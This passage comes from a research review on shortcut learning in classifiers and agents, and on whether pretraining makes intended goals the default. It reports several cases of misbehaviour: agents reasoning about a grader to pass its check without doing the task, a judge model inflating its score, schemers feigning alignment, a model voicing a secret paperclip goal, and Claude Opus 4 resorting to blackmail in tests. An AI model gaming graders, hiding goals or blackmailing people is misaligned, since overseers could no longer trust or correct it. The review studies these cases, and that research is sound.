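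Work on tool-using agents documents the credit problem but covers shortcuts less. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) describes search agents whose early tool errors make the rest of the episode incoherent. Training still updates the model on those later steps, and it may penalize sound early reasoning because the episode failed later. The paper proposes discarding the training signal from steps after the failure. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that training can make certain control tokens too likely, which disrupts tool calls and makes progress collapse or stall. Both are capability failures, but they confirm that training can credit the wrong tokens.

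Developers can make agent training more like classifier training by scoring individual steps with a *process reward model*, which supplies something closer to a label for each decision. This also gives the agent more scores to exploit. In the *RightDiff* experiments, to raise its score, a model listed too many differences when their number was not limited.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

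If reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly, it may have less opportunity to replace intended behaviour with a shortcut. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the change with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y))

It is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

One study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model, trained to pick up objects. The comparison covered dozens of settings for each method. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71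 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition experiment.

To find out why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differed in whether they used the model's own responses (on-policy training) and whether they learned from failed ones. Both on-policy methods preserved more of the model's old abilities, whether or not they learned from failures. In the image experiment, the researchers also calculated which correct labels would require the smallest change from the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from the responses a model trains on rather than from reinforcement itself.

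Their theorem states that, for a pass-or-fail reward and under certain technical conditions, policy-gradient training converges to

π† = argmin KL(π ‖ π₀), over all policies π that always earn the reward

where π₀ is the starting model. The earlier example, with 30 per cent intended method and 1 per cent shortcut, shows what this implies if both methods now always succeed. Treat each method as a single response. A policy that always uses the shortcut has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61, from the starting model. One that always uses the intended method has a divergence of ln(1/0.30), or 1.20. The minimum, ln(1/0.31) or 1.17, belongs to a policy that uses both in the original ratio of 30:1, and so takes the shortcut about 3 per cent of the time. If the starting figures were the other way round, the final model would take the shortcut 97 per cent of the time.

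On this account, when several solutions earn the same reward, reinforcement learning keeps their relative likelihoods the same as in the starting model. This helps only if pretraining has already made the intended behaviour more likely than the alternatives. The experiments measured lost abilities rather than shortcuts, so applying the result to shortcuts is an inference from the theorem.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also attribute the difference to on-policy data. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it usually made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning also caused substantially less forgetting when it used responses the model generated anew for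 each pass through the data.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. They argue that supervised fine-tuning seems to cause so much forgetting because researchers choose settings that maximize performance on the new task. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate (smaller changes at each step) and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved 9 more points on older tasks. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the worst forgetting, and with gentler settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

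Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and found that it did not reach the same performance on the new task, so the two teams disagree on an experimental point. Joshi and colleagues mainly compare with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that can see the example answer guides the model's own attempts. After careful tuning of both methods, self-distillation still did better on bar-exam questions. It gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while the other method gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Joshi and colleagues leave a full comparison with reinforcement learning to future work.

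Other results cast doubt on whether distance explains forgetting at all. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater KL divergence was associated with more forgetting on one data set but often with less on another, although each correlation was based on only six cases. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and found, in a small test, that reinforcement learning moved a model about as far as supervised fine-tuning but caused much less forgetting.

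A study of internal features may be more relevant to shortcuts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning quickly added many features to a 4-billion-parameter model and removed many old ones, while reinforcement learning changed fewer features, and changed them gradually. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses features it already has. Shortcuts could still arise, because they can come from badly weighted features, as in the last-layer experiments on classifiers.

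All these models are small compared with current frontier systems, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their result holds at that scale. Forgetting also occurs in reinforcement learning. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites earlier work in which models training on mathematical reasoning lost intermediate abilities under both methods.

### Reasoning about the task and the grader

Unlike a classifier, which cannot consider what its designers wanted, a language-model agent can write out its reasoning before it acts, and this could reduce shortcuts. For example, it might notice that its instruction is ambiguous and look for evidence about which reading the user meant.

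Reasoning could also help an agent find shortcuts. Suppose an agent is rewarded for correct answers, and in training the answer is always in the first document that a search returns. If the agent works this out, it can save effort by reading only that document. Without reasoning, it might take a very long time to develop the same habit through random variation. If the agent also reasons about how a grader checks its work, it can try to pass the check instead of doing the task. This matters especially when the reward is flawed.

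Si and colleagues added explanations to their prompts that named a feature before giving the label, such as a note that a review ended with an exclamation mark. These explanations made both models more likely to use the named feature, whether it was the standard one or the alternative. Written reasoning can therefore direct a model to a superficial feature as well as to a meaningful one. But the researchers wrote the explanations from templates, so the experiment does not show which feature a model would choose through its own reasoning.

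The drift in the *RightDiff* judge's reasons also suggests that even a model that starts with sensible reasoning may lose it if training rewards only the answer.

| Difference from classifier training | Expected effect on shortcuts | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The task is stated in words | Fewer, unless the model strongly prefers another feature | Moderate for prompts, from older models (Si and colleagues; Tamkin and colleagues); argued but untested in these studies for reinforcement learning |
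| The agent produces its own training data | Fewer that the starting model rarely tries; more that it does try and that earn reward more often | Strong for the mechanism, which follows from the formulas; argued for the effect on shortcuts |
| One reward covers a whole episode | More | Moderate that credit goes to the wrong steps; one direct result on shortcuts, in a judge model (*RightDiff*) |
| Reinforcement learning may move the model less | Preserves the starting model's preferences, good or bad | Moderate for less forgetting, with the cause in dispute (Shenfeld and colleagues; Joshi and colleagues); an inference for shortcuts |
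| The agent can reason about the task and the grader | Could go either way | Weak and indirect; mostly argued |

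## How pretraining on text changes which feature a model uses

Reinforcement learning can largely preserve the preferences a language model starts with, so those initial preferences matter a great deal. Pretraining on text may have made an abstract feature as easy to extract as a superficial one, contrary to Premise 3 (that proxies are more available than intended goals).

One way to find out which feature a pretrained model uses is to fine-tune it on labelled examples that fit two rules, then test it on examples where the rules give different labels. Most experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2022 and used models that are tiny by current standards. Their small scale let researchers vary the amount of pretraining and measure each feature's availability directly.

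Two of these models, BERT and RoBERTa, are *masked language models*. Pretraining hides about 15 per cent of the words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. To fine-tune the model, researchers add a small layer that outputs a label.

### Grammar against surface cues

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule fit the training data equally well. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. A model can apply the surface rule just by detecting "the", but to apply the grammatical rule it has to find the main verb, which in "Cats who are eating mice purr" is "purr", not "eating". Other surface rules concerned sentence length, word order or capital letters.

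The test sentences had one feature without the other. The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between the model's answers and those of the grammatical rule on these conflict cases. It is 1 if the model always follows grammar, −1 if it always follows the surface cue, and 0 if it favours neither. When both labels are equally common in the test and the model gives each answer equally often,

score = 2p − 1

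where p is the share of cases in which the model follows grammar. A model that does so 75 per cent of the time scores 0.5.

A model can't rely on a feature it doesn't represent, so Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on every feature separately, with unambiguous data, and excluded results for features the model failed to learn. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

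Most models learned most features in the unambiguous tests, even after pretraining on only a million words. But when the training data were fully ambiguous, only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred the grammatical rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the time. In further runs, Warstadt and colleagues replaced up to 1 per cent of the training examples with conflict cases labelled by the grammatical rule.

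| Words of pretraining | Share of conflict cases at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

Fine-tuning used about 10,000 examples, so 0.1 per cent is 10 sentences. For some pairs of features, those 10 were enough to make RoBERTa-base follow grammar, while the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

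The result also depended on the surface cue. RoBERTa-base usually relied on grammar rather than the word "the", even when "the" predicted the label perfectly. Most models made little use of sentence length. But the models had a strong tendency to rely on whether a sentence was capitalised like a title, which has no bearing on its grammar.

RoBERTa-base differs from the other 12 models in the kind of text it was pretrained on as well as the amount. Its text included news and web pages, while theirs came only from Wikipedia and e-books. The comparison among those 12 is therefore cleaner, and there too the models with more pretraining needed fewer conflict cases. The last-layer experiments on Waterbirds showed that a classifier can represent a feature without using it. Similarly, these language models could represent grammar early in pretraining but tended to use it only much later.

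### Measuring availability in bits

These results don't explain why the models ignored some surface cues and relied on others. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that two quantities determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses: how available each feature is after pretraining, and how much of the fine-tuning data breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

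They measured availability as *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model. The sender transmits the labels in blocks of increasing size. After each block, the receiver trains a classifier on all the labels so far and uses it to predict the next block. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to that label. This is about 0.01 bits when p is 99 per cent, 1 bit when p is 50 per cent, and 6.6 bits when p is 1 per cent. If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon becomes accurate and the total number of bits stays small.

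The intended feature's relative availability is the shortcut's description length divided by the intended feature's. If the ratio is above 1, the intended feature is easier to extract. The evidence against the shortcut is the share of training examples that contain the shortcut without the intended feature and have the opposite label.

Lovering and colleagues first tried this with a small network without pretraining. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The table shows two of the intended rules they used, with description lengths in bits.

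| Intended rule | Length for the shortcut | Length for the intended rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 360 | 290 | About 1.2 |
| The first number equals the last | 370 | 397,640 | About 0.001 |

The training set had 200,000 sequences. When the intended rule was "contains a 1", the network made no errors once 200 of the sequences (0.1 per cent) contained a 2 but no 1, although relying on the 2 would have misclassified only those 200 training examples. When the intended rule was "first equals last", the network kept using the shortcut even when a large portion of the training data contradicted it.

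However, the ratio of 0.001 is not precise. The length of 397,640 bits is about 2 bits per label, twice as many as guessing would need. Lovering and colleagues attribute such high values to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes.

They then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 data sets that each paired a grammatical rule with a shortcut. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical because the verb agrees with "teachers". In the training data, grammatical sentences also had a singular noun, such as "lawyer", just before the verb. Changing "wound" to "wounds" keeps the singular noun before the verb but makes the sentence ungrammatical.

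For each data set, they found the smallest share of such correcting examples that gave nearly perfect performance. Models needed a smaller share when the intended feature was more available relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was more available than the shortcut, the models used the intended feature even if the two had always occurred together in training.

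GPT-2 has the weakest correlation, and it is the most similar of these models to current ones because it is pretrained to predict how a passage continues. The measure of availability is also close to what it is supposed to predict. Lovering and colleagues measured the availability of a grammatical rule by training the model to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is the distinction it has to learn from the correcting examples. They also say they have not shown that the relationship is causal. To test whether it is, researchers could make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and then check whether the model uses it more, similar to the Waterbirds experiment that removed the background's colour.

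*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) uses the same measure and reports that most of the reduction in description length for linguistic features comes within the first 100 million words of pretraining, and sooner for syntax. This agrees with the finding that models represent grammar long before they use it in preference to other features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the measure to GPT-2 models trained on rewards.

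Description length may also explain why availability and evidence can substitute for each other. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule plus corrections for the rule's errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total only after about 3,300 examples. If pretraining shortens the intended rule's description to 200 bits, about 520 examples are enough. But if the shortcut is never wrong in training, it needs no corrections. The learner will then prefer it however much data there is, unless pretraining makes the intended rule's description shorter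 than the shortcut's.

The paper tested its predictions on partly artificial data and found that they matched what learners did when the correlation changed.

### The contribution of a few counterexamples

Pretrained models already had a reputation for resisting shortcuts on ordinary data sets when Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set, MNLI, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually follows from it. A test set called HANS contains many pairs where it does not. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

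| Model | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Pretraining clearly helped, and larger models and more text helped further. But MNLI contains 727 examples, about 0.2 per cent of the data, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first and still does not follow from it. To test whether the models had learned from these, Tu and colleagues removed the examples most like them, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and with 6.4 per cent removed, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect.

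The counterexamples also took longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned to avoid the shortcut.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from rare patterns in the fine-tuning data but not extrapolate to patterns missing from it. Results were weaker on a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Quora's collection of question pairs has 247 counterexamples to the rule that questions with the same words mean the same thing. On a test of such pairs, the pretrained models got between 36 and 43 per cent right, against 41 per cent for BERT-base without pretraining. The sentences in this test were longer and more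 complex than those in HANS, and models learned them slowly even when trained on them directly.

This conclusion seems to conflict with RoBERTa-base's preference for grammar when the training data contained no counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues' two quantities could reconcile the results. After enough pretraining, the model may find a main verb about as easily as the word "the", so it needs little or no evidence against the shortcut. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world, and is probably much harder for the model than detecting word overlap. This explanation is plausible, but neither team measured the description lengths that would test it for these tasks.

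### Words that the intended rule also needs

A reader needs repeated words and negations to judge what a sentence implies, but doesn't need the grass in a photo to recognize a cow. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing it would change the label, and its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for the sentence to contradict a claim that the differential will grow, but isn't sufficient on its own.

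Which remedies work depends on whether a cue is irrelevant to the label or necessary for predicting it. Joshi, Pan and He added two exclamation marks to some MNLI examples as an irrelevant cue and compared them with word overlap, a necessary one. They balanced the training data so that neither cue predicted the label, then trained RoBERTa-large on examples with a cue and tested it on examples without it, and the reverse. Accuracy was similar on both groups for the exclamation marks but not for overlap. Erasing the exclamation marks from the model's internal features also made little difference, while erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest examples.

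They also report that RoBERTa-large was right in 99.9 per cent of HANS cases where the second sentence followed from the first, but in only 56.2 per cent of cases where it did not. The average of 77 per cent in Tu and colleagues' results therefore hides a worst-group accuracy about as low as that of the Waterbirds classifier. On MNLI's own high-overlap examples, however, the model was right 93.6 per cent of the time when the second sentence did not follow. Part of the failure on HANS may thus come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, rather than from reliance on overlap.

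A shortcut is a decision rule, so showing that a model responds to a word does not show that it takes a shortcut. The model might interpret "not" together with the rest of the sentence, as a person would, or it might treat every "not" as a sign of contradiction. Only a conflict test can distinguish these two rules.

### Why predicting hidden words might help

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why pretraining could protect a model from shortcuts based on single words. The theory considers a word that often accompanies a label, and assumes that the rest of the sentence completely determines that label. For example, in a data set of hateful and harmless comments, the word "gay" may appear mostly in hateful ones, although the rest of each comment shows whether it is hateful.

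A network without pretraining can easily detect X₁, while X₂ is long and complicated. Masked-word training hides X₁ and makes the model predict it from the context, which teaches it to calculate

Π = P(X₁ | X₂)

Π is a new feature that depends only on the context. Chiang proves that, if the model predicts this probability perfectly, Π is at least as informative about the label as the word itself:

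I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. Π captures all the information the context gives about the word, so once Π is known, the word and the context give no further information about each other. Since the context determines the label, the word then gives no further information about the label either.

As an invented example, suppose that half of all comments are hateful, and that the word has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in any hateful context and a 10 per cent chance in any harmless one. The word then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the label. Π is 0.9 for hateful contexts and 0.1 for harmless ones, so it determines the label completely and carries the full 1 bit. The model could then classify comments by checking whether Π is above 0.5.

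Chiang also shows that a suitable algorithm can learn from Π about as quickly as from X₁. This does not guarantee that gradient descent will use Π. In practice, a fine-tuned model also sees the whole sentence, including the word. The model also learns to predict every other word, and some of those predictions may depend on X₁ and be more informative than Π. The theorem covers masked-word training, so it does not directly apply to models that predict only the next word.

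Chiang tested the mechanism by pretraining models with and without the suspect words hidden. The first column gives the percentage of harmless comments mentioning minority groups that a model wrongly labelled hateful. The second gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for recognising names that had not appeared in training.

| Pretraining | False alarms | Score on unfamiliar names |
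|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 38.7 |
| Suspect words never hidden | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| Same number of random words left visible instead | 25.7 | 56.5 |

Hiding the suspect words during pretraining helped, as the theory predicts. Pretraining reduced false alarms by 20.6 points when it hid those words and still reduced them by 13.8 points when it never did. For names, the reductions were 17.8 and 14.5 points. Most of the benefit of pretraining in these experiments must therefore come from something other than hiding those words.

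### Newer models

Later work repeats the basic design with more capable models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a small set of arithmetic examples. In each example, the answer equalled both the first input plus 2 and the second input minus 2. On test cases where the two rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3 per cent of the time and the second 34.7 per cent. The model may have favoured the first rule because its input came first, because it used addition rather than subtraction, or because its input was written in Chinese numerals and the other in English words.

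Adding an instruction to the training prompts did not reliably determine which input the model used. When the instruction named the first input, the model used that input in 54.2 per cent of test cases, less often than without any instruction. When it named the second, the figure was 51.6 per cent. The tests omitted the instruction to measure what the model had learned in training. Either rule still produced every training answer, so the model did not need to use the instruction.

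Gao and colleagues got a much better result by also training the model not to give the correct answer after a misleading instruction. The model then followed the intended rule in at least 96 per cent of cases. A description in words can therefore determine which rule a model learns, provided that training makes the description matter.

In another experiment, the same model learned to diagnose patients from written cases. Some training cases included an early suggested diagnosis, which was right 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 65.8 per cent of new cases right without a suggestion and 37.0 per cent with a misleading one. Some reliance on a suggestion that is usually right is reasonable, but the suggestions added no clinical evidence, and following misleading ones lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 29 points.

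*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) comes closer to testing a choice between two goals. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on text before fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about a charter, then fine-tuned it on examples where following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same action. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Small amounts of conflicting fine-tuning data undermined this result. Midtraining was also less effective when the text described a behaviour without giving direct examples and the fine-tuning data contained none either.

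The charter experiment supports the idea that prior text can determine how a model generalizes from ambiguous training data. It also shows that a few contrary examples can lead a model away from the intended rule, in this case the charter. The 727 counterexamples in MNLI had the opposite effect, leading models away from a shortcut.

### From grammar to goals

The evidence best supports the view that pretraining changes which features are most available, meaning easiest for a model to use. Some abstract features become as available as surface ones, or more so, and a model may then use them even when its training data contains no evidence against the shortcut. Pretrained models still use the most available features. RoBERTa-base relied on capital letters rather than grammar, and most of the models in Tu and colleagues' study relied on word overlap once counterexamples were scarce. The classifier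 results therefore can't establish that proxies are more available than intended goals in a pretrained agent, because the order of availability found in networks without text pretraining may no longer hold.

It is much less clear that the new order favours intended goals. A grammatical rule is a poor stand-in for an intended goal, partly because predicting hidden words directly rewards knowledge of grammar. A model that can't tell which noun a verb agrees with will often predict the wrong verb form. Predicting text may also require some grasp of what people want, but these experiments do not measure how easily a model can use that grasp. Warstadt and colleagues expect high-level features, such as whether one sentence follows from another, to need more pretraining than the simple ones they tested.

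The choice between a grammatical rule and a surface cue also differs from one an agent might face, between "do what benefits the user" and "do what the user will approve of". Both of these are abstract ideas that people often write about, so a model that always preferred meaning to capital letters could still learn the wrong one. The charter experiment avoids part of this problem because following a charter and making a profit are both meaningful motives, but its result came after the model was given extra text that promoted one of them.

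The grammar experiments are relevant to the mechanism even if they don't resemble goals. They indicate that a feature's availability after pretraining helps predict which rule a model learns, and researchers could measure availability for other pairs of concepts. For example, they could compare the description lengths of benefit and approval in a pretrained model, fine-tune the model on cases where the two agree, and then test it on cases where they conflict. This would still only test single choices, so premise 4 would need separate evidence.

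## The argument that pretraining makes intended goals the default

Some researchers expect pretraining to do for goals roughly what it did for grammar, and make the intended one the easiest to learn. Their *default-goal argument* has four steps:

1. People write about the world in terms of human concepts, such as honesty, harm and what somebody wants.
2. A model that predicts their writing well comes to represent these concepts.
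3. Later training mostly selects among things the model already represents and adds little.
4. Of the represented goals that fit the later training, it tends to select the intended one.

If the argument is sound, proxies are not generally more available than intended goals in a pretrained agent, so premise 3 is false for such agents regardless of how image classifiers behave.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out an early version in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Neural networks that learn only to predict represent trees as distinct things, sometimes with one neuron or one direction in their internal activity. A simulation of every molecule in a forest also contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it represents them separately. Wentworth explains the networks' behavior by arguing that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing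 that still matters far away from it. The summary leaves out details such as the exact positions of a tree's molecules.

He thinks human values are probably similar, and gives a 70 per cent chance that networks trained for prediction represent them in some simple form. Although he is sympathetic to the argument, he has most doubt about what happens after step 2, and gives only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that later training would then settle on that representation. Multiplying the two figures gives 7 to 14 per cent, and he puts the chance of the whole route working at about 10 per cent.

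### Counting possible goals

Opponents of the default-goal argument often begin with the number of goals that would fit the training. *Counting arguments in AI safety* defines a *counting argument* as one that infers that an X is much more likely than a Y because there are many more possible Xs, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so training will probably not produce one of them.

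Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. Their target is the claim that AI systems will probably become schemers, which pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, but the parody applies to counting arguments in general. It concerns a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that give the right answer on every training example is

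19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

The number of these functions has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of the functions are useless on new sums. A counting argument would imply that the network had learned a useless one, but in practice such networks generalise to new sums.

Networks that generalise badly are also easy to find if you look for them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing gets 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent on the same test, although many of the bad solutions were close by. Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent is nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit the training data.

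The parody defeats any argument that gives every possible goal the same weight. But it concerns new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and a shortcut can work on those too, as one did on Waterbirds. The availability account also predicts strong preferences among the rules that fit the training data, and the parody does not show that the preferred rule is the intended one.

CoinRun is better evidence for Belrose and Pope's side. Displacing the coin in a few training levels made the agent far more reliable, even though countless peculiar goals still matched "get the coin" in every training level. A defender of the counting argument can reply by weighting each goal by how easily training finds it. The conclusion then depends entirely on the weights, which nobody has calculated for the goals of a language-model agent.

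Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. They see goals as a way to categorise patterns of behaviour, and they don't expect there to be a separate component where training could put one goal or another. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. Natural selection could not distinguish the two aims where most little black dots were flies. Belrose and Pope reply that selection only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

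The behavioural definition of a goal used here is close to Belrose and Pope's, but it doesn't remove the puzzle. A conflict test, such as flicking a black pellet past the frog, could partly answer Fodor's question. Agents will likewise face situations that training did not cover, and Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which patterns from the training data will dominate there.

### A character chosen from many

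In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give a detailed version of step 3. They point out that predicting text often means predicting people. To continue a story about a man deciding whether to recommend an ex-colleague for a job he wants himself, a model has to keep track of what both characters want. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and colleagues, this stage, called post-training, refines the model's picture of the Assistant, and the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

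Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from inside the networks. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific. An autoencoder fitted to a pretrained model usually works well on the same model after post-training, and in one comparison they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. Other researchers found a direction in the network's activity that indicates how assistant-like the model's current character is. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current tools overstate how much a model reuses.

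Marks and colleagues also report a result that fits this argument less well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user tosses a coin, promising a probability puzzle if it lands heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so post-training had changed what the model predicts even when the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, but they do not rule out that the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own.

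They expect reuse to be the rule because simulated personas already provide a flexible way to pursue goals, and because developers mostly train for things a helpful person might do. Much longer reinforcement learning, or training in settings unlike anything people write about, could weaken these reasons. The model seemed to them to predict behaviour no worse during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

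Even if the persona selection model is entirely correct, it doesn't establish step 4, because models learn bad characters as well as good ones in pretraining. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The goal almost certainly came from the pretraining text, as step 3 would lead us to expect, and no developer intended it.

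### Yudkowsky and Soares's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept much of steps 1 and 2. In *If AIs are trained on human data ...*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they consider whether training on human data makes a system more inclined to value what people value, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is vastly easier but still hopeless. They write that human concepts may get mixed up in whatever drives an AI system, but that caring about something in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

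*Why would an AI steer toward anything other ...*, on the same website, gives their alternative to step 4. An AI system that has learned to paint a barn red might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, and most likely a mixture of such things. All of these preferences produce a red barn in training, but they would produce different behaviour in a system that was much more intelligent or had more control over its surroundings. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares similarly expects such systems to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". He adds that a model's convincing answers to moral questions mostly show that it can predict what people want to hear.

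Monkeys at typewriters are a poor comparison because they hit every key with equal probability, and whether training resembles this is what's in dispute. A language model trained on Shakespeare can easily produce the opening of *Hamlet*. The barn example is better because it describes ordinary underspecification, and CoinRun shows that this happens. But the example gives no reason to expect strange preferences over intended ones in a system that has already learned from human text.

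Yudkowsky and Soares draw that reason largely from evolution, which selected people for reproduction, yet few people are interested in donating to sperm banks. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this is an analogy in place of evidence. The analogy also omits pretraining. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to reuse, whereas a language model represents something close to "what the user wants" before reinforcement learning begins.

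*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* answers the argument from current assistants' good behaviour by pointing to edge cases, such as tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Edge cases are the right place to look, for the same reason that researchers use conflict tests. But people blackmail each other, in life and in fiction, so this case is better evidence that post-training can leave bad human patterns in place than that it produces alien ones.

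The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He agrees that motives unlike human ones would make an AI system's behavior harder to predict in unfamiliar cases. He treats this as a separate concern from the book's central argument and is more optimistic than its authors that relying on such systems might work.

### Rival goals in the same text

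A model that predicts detective stories well must represent poisoning, but developers do not conclude that it wants to poison anyone. Zack M. Davis, who is fairly hopeful about what networks learn, writes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that having the right concept is necessary for doing the right thing, though perhaps not sufficient. The default-goal argument also needs later training to connect the right concept to behaviour, and text describes many other concepts that training could connect to behaviour instead.

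Wentworth identifies the most troublesome candidate as the process that produced the training data. Developers cannot train on human values directly, only on data about them, such as graders' ratings. A model can also learn to predict the process that produced those ratings, and that process fits them better than human values do. He therefore expects success only if the data are good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal the collection process, and he warns that there may be no data that meet both conditions.

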